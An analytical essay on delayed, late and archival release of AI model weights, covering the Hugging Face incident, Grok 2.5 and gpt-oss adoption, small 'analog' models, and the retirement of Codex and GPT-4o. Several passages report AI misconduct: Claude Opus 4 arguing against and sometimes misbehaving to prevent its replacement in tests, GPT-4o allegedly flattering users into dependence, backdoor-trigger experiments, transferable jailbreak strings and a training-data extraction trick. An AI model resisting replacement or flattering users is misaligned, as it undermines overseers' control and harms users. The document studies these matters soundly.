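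*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that open models had let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". It also quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, who concluded that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese ones perform. Sacks's point supports looser filters, which a company can provide without publishing weights. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) argues that an American ban on Chinese models would have left the team with only the tools that had refused to help, though Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors.

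The case also shows that a short delay can matter. According to NVIDIA (2026), Z.AI published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, 23 days before the attack began. If Z.AI had waited another 30 days, the weights would have come out on 16 July, after the attack was over.

The team may not have needed such a new model. Reading an attacker's records may take less skill than carrying out the attack, and Hugging Face didn't report how older open models would have done.

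A delayed release from Anthropic might also have been enough. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly matched GLM-5.2 in UK AISI's simulated attacks, and if Anthropic had published Opus 4.5's weights after six months, Hugging Face could have had them by early June. The incident is therefore a better argument against keeping every strong model closed permanently than against a six-month delay.

Another remedy would have been to give the team a hosted model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI later did this by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. But a defender would need to join such a scheme before an attack, and would still have to send sensitive records to another company.

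One incident can't show how often defenders need open models, or how often criminals use the same models to cause harm. Hugging Face's business also depends on open models, although it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It recommended choosing a model that can run in-house and testing it before an emergency.

### What is an old model still worth?

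Researchers have the most to gain from an old model's weights. On a hosted service they can usually see only a model's answers, and the provider may change the model between one experiment and the next. With the weights, they can trace how the model arrives at an answer, alter its internal workings and let others repeat the experiment on exactly the same model. If a model misled its users, researchers can't find out why by studying another company's open model.

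Researchers can still find a model's faults if its weights are published a year late, but by then most customers have moved to newer models, so the people affected by a fault benefit less from its discovery. The findings are more likely to help if the developer's newer models share the fault.

Meta's Llama models show how long researchers can keep using the same weights. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* found that AI papers still mentioned Llama more than any other open family in the second quarter of 2026. A mention doesn't prove that anyone ran the model. But *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that about a tenth of new fine-tuned and adapted models on Hugging Face were still based on Llama, although Meta had released few new models in the previous year.

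Customers who just wanted good answers left much sooner. Among the ten most used open models on OpenRouter each month, Meta's share of the text processed fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. An old model can stay useful to people who study or adapt it long after it has stopped being useful as a general assistant. But people built tools and experiments around Llama while it was new, an advantage that a late release lacks.

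A small firm or public body may not need a frontier model. A city council that uses AI to sort letters about housing benefit needs low costs, privacy and a model that doesn't change without notice. But newer open models can offer all of these, often with better results, so the council gains little from the late release of an old one. It would gain more if its rules excluded Chinese models and few other new open models were available.

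### Do people adopt late releases?

Grok 2.5 is the clearest test, and few people seem to have built on it. In early September 2026, a year after xAI released the weights, the model's download page, *Grok 2*, showed 9,066 downloads in the previous month and seven fine-tuned versions. None of the hosting companies connected to the page offered the model, although 92 users had asked for one to do so.

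OpenAI published gpt-oss eighteen days before xAI published Grok 2.5. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for its size and found that the larger gpt-oss model had reached roughly 17–20 times its target. The gpt-oss models had also overtaken all of Mistral's open models in total downloads.

The year's delay explains only part of this difference. Grok 2.5 is a download of about 500 gigabytes and needs eight specialised chips to run. Its licence is restrictive, and the European Open Source AI Index found no training code, research paper or description of the training data, which makes the model less useful for research. OpenAI's model was smaller and had a permissive licence. DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.AI's GLM-4.7 were published without a delay and still fell well short of their download targets.

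Muse Spark Open, released after a much shorter wait, started better. Seven services offered it from the first day, and Meta made the weights available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Hugging Face. This shows that companies expected demand, but not how many people used the model.

Download counts are a rough measure of use. A large company may download a model once and run it for thousands of employees, while an automated test may download a small one every day. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads from the site, and by August no model from 2026 had reached the top 25. Most of these downloads would continue if developers delayed only their largest models.

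### Publishing a small copy first

Researchers might not have to wait for the large model if its developer published a small one made in the same way. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose making this compulsory. One to three months after launching a frontier model, a company would have to publish an "analog" with 0.5–5% as many parameters, or 14–140 billion for a model the size of Kimi K3.

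The company would give the small model a similar design to the large one, train it on the same data with the same objectives, and then train it further to imitate the large model. It would have to check that the small model didn't help people misuse or copy the large one. It would then publish the small model's weights under a permissive licence, with a general description of the data and enough detail for others to repeat the process. The scheme would be voluntary for the first year. After that, regulators could fine companies that didn't comply or suspend their future releases.

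The plan assumes that a safety method developed on the small model will also work on the large one. In one experiment, researchers including a co-author of the proposal gave models a hidden trigger that made them misbehave. They found a change to the internal activity of a 0.5-billion-parameter model that almost stopped the misbehavior. When they translated the change for a 3-billion-parameter model, the trigger's success rate in that model fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. Another team transferred similar changes from a 1-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one.

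The larger model in these experiments was six to eight times the size of the smaller one, but under the proposal it would be 20 to 200 times the size. A small model may also lack the ability that worries people. If it can't plan a long attack on a company's network, researchers can't use it to learn how to stop the large model from doing so. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models and that the research on transfer is at an early stage.

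Their cost estimate of $92,759 for a model with 8 billion parameters looks too low. It is about 0.1% of what they assume a frontier model costs. But training cost on the same data should be roughly proportional to model size, so if the frontier model cost $100 million, the smaller one would cost $500,000 to $5 million. They recognise this relationship and expect shared data and equipment to lower the cost. A leading developer could afford even the higher figure.

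Lost sales could matter more. Many customers might need only a good imitation of a frontier model, and rivals could learn from it. Upadhyay and colleagues point out that Meta reported no measurable loss of revenue from publishing Llama, but Meta wasn't selling a stronger closed model that Llama could replace.

Meta has since come close to trying the idea with Muse Glimmer, which has 3.7% as many parameters as Muse Spark Open. Hugging Face (2026) describes it as suited to programming, document analysis and personal assistants, so it is a useful product as well as a possible research tool. Meta trained it to imitate Muse Spark, but that doesn't by itself meet the proposal's requirement to train both models on the same data.

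Meta later published the large model too, so researchers can now develop a safety method on Glimmer and test it on a related model 27 times the size. If such methods usually fail that test, the proposal loses its main safety argument, though small firms would still get a free model they can run themselves.

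## Should the weights of retired models be opened or only preserved?

People without a model's weights can use it only while a company hosts it. Once the company retires the model, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment that relied on it. Retirement seems like a natural time to publish the weights, because the company has already given up the income it was protecting by withholding them. Most developers have kept the weights private or haven't said what they do with them.

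### What researchers lost with Codex

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing computer code. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reported that 96 papers on one preprint server mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and described this as an undercount.

A researcher who repeats one of those studies on a newer model and gets a different result can't tell whether the original study was wrong or the two models just differ, even if the newer model is better. OpenAI told Codex users to switch to GPT-3.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* described GPT-3.5 as probably better at programming, while AI Snake Oil found it worse in some settings.

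After the criticism, OpenAI said researchers could apply to keep using Codex. It didn't make clear who counted as a researcher or how long the access would last. At the time, it also kept fixed versions of its newer models for only three months. AI Snake Oil suggested that researchers use open models such as BLOOM, which no company can take away.

Companies now give more warning before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for most models, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises 60 days. This helps customers who need to move their software to another model, but not someone who wants to check a published result two years later.

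### The campaign to save GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025, the day GPT-5 launched. Many paying users protested, and within days OpenAI brought it back for them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Platformer that the company had "screwed some things up" and hadn't considered how attached some people were to particular models.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o for good. It wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now offered the warmth people had liked. The petition *Save GPT-4o* called the figure skewed, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o and the system kept switching paying users to GPT-5. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% was still hundreds of thousands of people.

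GPT-4o remained available to programmers through the API, but not in every version. On 17 February, OpenAI withdrew the API copy of the version used in ChatGPT. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) says OpenAI never offered a fixed copy of that later version, so the GPT-4o that people had been talking to in ChatGPT was the first to disappear. *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (Digital Matters, 2026) listed the original May 2024 version among the models due to end on that date. OpenAI plans to withdraw the last two versions on 14 January 2027. It announced this three months ahead, half the notice its policy now promises for generally available models.

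Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published on X between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 42% wanted access to GPT-4o and 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. Only 3.5% asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently, such as open weights. These figures are rough because Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini and hadn't yet checked the reliability of this part. OpenAI also plans to shut down GPT-4o mini on 14 January, after which other researchers will have trouble repeating the classification.

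Petitions also drew more support for keeping GPT-4o available than for releasing its weights. QbitAI (量子位) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that by 11 October 2026, 23,930 people had signed a petition asking OpenAI to keep the model available, but only 472 had signed *Save GPT-4o*, which asks for the weights. Another petition for the weights had 1,234 signatures by mid-February, according to *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (Damore, 2026). Most people who miss GPT-4o want to talk to it in an app, and publishing the weights wouldn't by itself let them do that.

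The licence terms would therefore matter a lot. *Save GPT-4o* asks for a non-commercial research licence. But campaigners estimate that GPT-4o has 200–500 billion parameters, so most of its fans would need a company to run it for them, and a non-commercial licence would probably stop companies from selling that service. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the March 2025 version under the Apache 2.0 licence, which would allow companies to charge for running it. If OpenAI refused, the coalition wanted at least a public promise not to delete the model.

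In October a campaigner known as BlueBeba proposed "archival open weights", under which OpenAI would publish the finished model but none of its data, tools or training methods. He compared this to sharing a dish without the recipe. QbitAI reported that OpenAI hadn't responded to the campaigners' demands.

### The people who wanted it gone

Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) welcomed GPT-4o's retirement as a victory for families who say the model harmed their relatives. The organisation has brought more than half of the thirteen lawsuits that a California judge allowed to proceed together. It describes GPT-4o as a defective product that flattered people to win their trust, made them emotionally dependent and encouraged some to harm themselves. The courts haven't yet ruled on these allegations.

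Open models overtook GPT-4o at programming and hacking long ago, so publishing it would add little in those areas. But comparisons of models' abilities miss another danger. The coalition points out that OpenAI's August 2024 safety report rated GPT-4o low-risk for hacking, biology and autonomy. However, the same report rated its persuasiveness borderline medium, and it covered an earlier version than the one the coalition wants.

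The campaigners' best argument also weakens the claim that publication would be harmless. They say that no other model is like GPT-4o, and among the posts in which Wu found a reason for keeping it, 28% mentioned the lack of an equal alternative. If they are right, no model that people can already download has the same emotional pull. A published copy would also lack the system OpenAI added in September 2025, which moved sensitive conversations to another model regardless of which one the user had chosen.

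One reasonable reply is that anyone who wants to build a flattering companion can already train an open model to be one. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who had started making their own substitutes. Another petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, argues that the model worked as an assistive technology for neurodivergent people. Adults who found it useful have a real claim, and so do people whose relatives it may have harmed. OpenAI could serve some of the first group by offering adults a hosted version with safeguards, which it could still change or withdraw.

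### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it uses significantly internally from then on. The promise lasts at least as long as Anthropic exists, but it doesn't give anyone else a right to the weights or cover what would happen to them if the company closed.

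Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it, record its preferences about future models, and keep the record with the weights. It didn't promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more help to users attached to a particular model, and Anthropic then did both.

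Two of Anthropic's four reasons also came up with Codex and GPT-4o: some users value a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. A third is safety. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and it sometimes misbehaved when testers left it no ethical way to prevent its replacement. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less alarming if it isn't final, though its announcement offers no evidence that the promise changes their behaviour.

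The remaining reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. This is a reason against deletion, but it doesn't clearly favour publication. If a model has interests, Anthropic could protect them only while it controlled the model. Once the weights were public, anyone could retrain a copy or run it in ways the original model had objected to.

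Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* described two exceptions to normal practice: all paying users of Anthropic's app could keep using the model, and programmers could apply for access. Opus 3's interview answers had included a wish to keep sharing its thoughts, so Anthropic also gave it a blog, which staff would review but not edit. Anthropic acknowledged that the interview setting can bias a model's answers.

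Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models. Between February and November 2026 it retired seven more, including Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and seems not to have kept any of them running in the same way. It still hopes to make past models available again at some point, but it hasn't said that this would mean publishing weights, even for Opus 3, which dates from March 2024.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's commitments went beyond anything he had seen from other laboratories, but he wanted a practical way to preserve access as well as the weights.

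### What other developers have promised

OpenAI's promises are less formal. When it retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in spring 2025, Altman wrote that the company would keep the weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians, according to TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. He didn't say which historians the drive was for, or when they could use it. OpenAI's retirement policy covers when customers will lose access to a model and the possibility that some can pay for dedicated computers to keep using it, but not what happens to the weights. *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, asks whether the company keeps or deletes them, without requesting access.

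In January 2025 OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, said the company was thinking about opening older models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, but the open models it released that August were new. Google doesn't appear to have made any public promise to preserve or publish its retired Gemini models. xAI has published old Grok models, so users can preserve those themselves.

### Five things to do with an old model

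| Option | Cost to the developer | Can the developer reverse it? | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the weights | Almost nothing | No | People whose private data the model memorised |
| Keep them privately | Storage and protection against theft | Yes | The developer's own researchers |
| Deposit them with an archive | The same, plus staff to supervise access | Yes, if the agreement allows it | Outside researchers, courts and historians |
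| Keep a paid or research service running | Chips and engineers for every model | Yes | Existing users, and researchers who need only the answers |
| Publish them | Preparation, safety tests and perhaps lost sales | No | Researchers, hosting companies and anyone with the hardware, including criminals |

Deleting a retired model saves very little money. Grok 2.5 would fit on an ordinary portable drive, though guarding a valuable file costs more than storing it. Deletion makes sense mainly when a company had no right to the training data. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built with customers' pictures. Deleting GPT-4o could also destroy evidence, since experts on both sides of the lawsuits may want to test the model.

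Running a model costs much more. If a model needs eight specialised chips, as Grok 2.5 does, and each costs $2 an hour, keeping it available all year costs about $140,000 (8 × $2 × 8,760 hours). Eight such models would cost $1.1 million. A large AI company could afford that, but it may prefer to use scarce chips for models that more people want. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, and that its costs grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

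Readers of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* on the forum LessWrong discussed a cheaper alternative to running old models full-time, in which a company would restart them from time to time. One day a month would cost about $4,600 a year at the same prices. One reader expected this to have most of the costs of a full-time service and few of the benefits, presumably because engineers would still have to keep the old software working. But one day a month might be enough for a scientist who wants to check a result.

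An archive would suit research better than a hosted service. A university or national library could hold a copy on secure computers and let approved researchers examine and retrain it there, which they can't do through an API. The copy would also still exist if the company closed. The archive would need enough chips to run the model and enough security to prevent theft, and every extra copy is another one that somebody could steal. No leading developer seems to have arranged this yet.

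Keeping the weights, privately or in an archive, is the minimum, because it costs little and lets a company decide later whether to publish them. But a company can use that as an excuse never to decide. Private storage also leaves scientists who need Codex and users who miss GPT-4o without access to those models.

### Is a retired model safe to publish?

One argument for opening retired models' weights is that a model sold for a year will usually have downloadable equals by the time it retires, at least in general ability. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, and Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 a year after releasing it and Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months.

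A company may retire a model before open-weight models have caught up with it. Anthropic marked Claude Mythos Preview as deprecated, the stage before retirement, on 9 June 2026, only two months after giving selected defenders access. It hasn't set a retirement date. If it had retired the model and published the weights that day, attackers would have had a model that could build complete attacks about three months before Anthropic's researchers reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could. Companies retire models for many reasons that don't make them safer to download. OpenAI shut down a group of older models in 2026 to improve reliability and simplify customers' choices, according to a *Deprecation notice* it sent to developers.

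Opening an old model's weights can also expose newer models. For example, people who study Muse Spark Open can learn about the closed Muse Spark 1.3, which shares its base. In 2023 researchers found strings of text that made open models ignore their safety training, and the same strings often worked on closed models. Attackers might find such strings more easily if they have the weights of a closely related model.

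But the overlap shrinks with each generation. At the rate Zhang and colleagues estimated, the ability a developer carries forward would keep only about 25–36% of its value after two years. A developer that has since trained a new base model with different methods risks less by publishing the old one. Publication could also help the developer, because outsiders might find a weakness in the old model that it can repair in the new one.

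Waiting does less to protect privacy. Models memorise some of the text they train on, and in 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to reveal passages of its training data, including people's contact details, by asking it to repeat a single word forever. A company hosting a model can block such a trick as soon as it learns of it, but people who have the weights can keep trying new ones for years. A company that trained a model partly on customers' conversations should be especially careful about releasing the weights, because a customer's medical secrets are still private two years later.

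One reply is that every open model carries some risk of this kind, and developers can search for memorised data before publishing. They can also remove part of a model. The #keep4o community, for example, asked only for text weights, which would leave out GPT-4o's ability to speak and so avoid giving people a new tool for imitating voices. If a search turned up a lot of private data, an archive with supervised access would be the better choice, because the company could retrain the model to suppress the data but people with the weights might undo that.

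### Software licences that open on a set date

Some software companies use licences that set when their code will become open source. Under the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced in 2016, a company publishes a program's source code immediately but restricts commercial use. Each version becomes fully open source on a date the company chooses or four years after its first publication, whichever comes first. HashiCorp adopted this licence in 2023 for Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud computers. A similar licence from the software company Sentry shortens the wait to two years.

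The purpose is commercial. For a few years, rivals can't compete with the company by selling its own product, and customers know they will eventually be free to use the code as they like. The permission takes effect automatically, so nobody has to remember the promise or approve the release.

The Business Source License lets everyone read and copy the code from the first day and delays only the legal permission to use it freely. This wouldn't work for a dangerous model, because the license can restrain a competitor but a criminal would ignore it. A developer worried about misuse therefore has to withhold the weights file itself.

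Weights also age differently from code. A four-year-old database rarely gives anyone a dangerous new ability, and people can read a program and repair its faults one at a time, but nobody can read a model's weights that way or reliably remove a single skill. Four years is also a very long time in AI. A four-year delay starting at GPT-4o's launch would end in May 2028, more than two years after most users lost access to the model.

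The automatic date is still worth copying. Someone has to release the weights when the wait ends, and a company can forget, change its mind or go bankrupt. Software customers sometimes guard against this by having a supplier leave its source code with a third party, which releases it if the supplier fails. An AI developer could likewise leave a copy of the weights with an archive, along with a publication date and a set of safety tests. The archive would run the tests shortly before that date and publish the weights only if the model passed.
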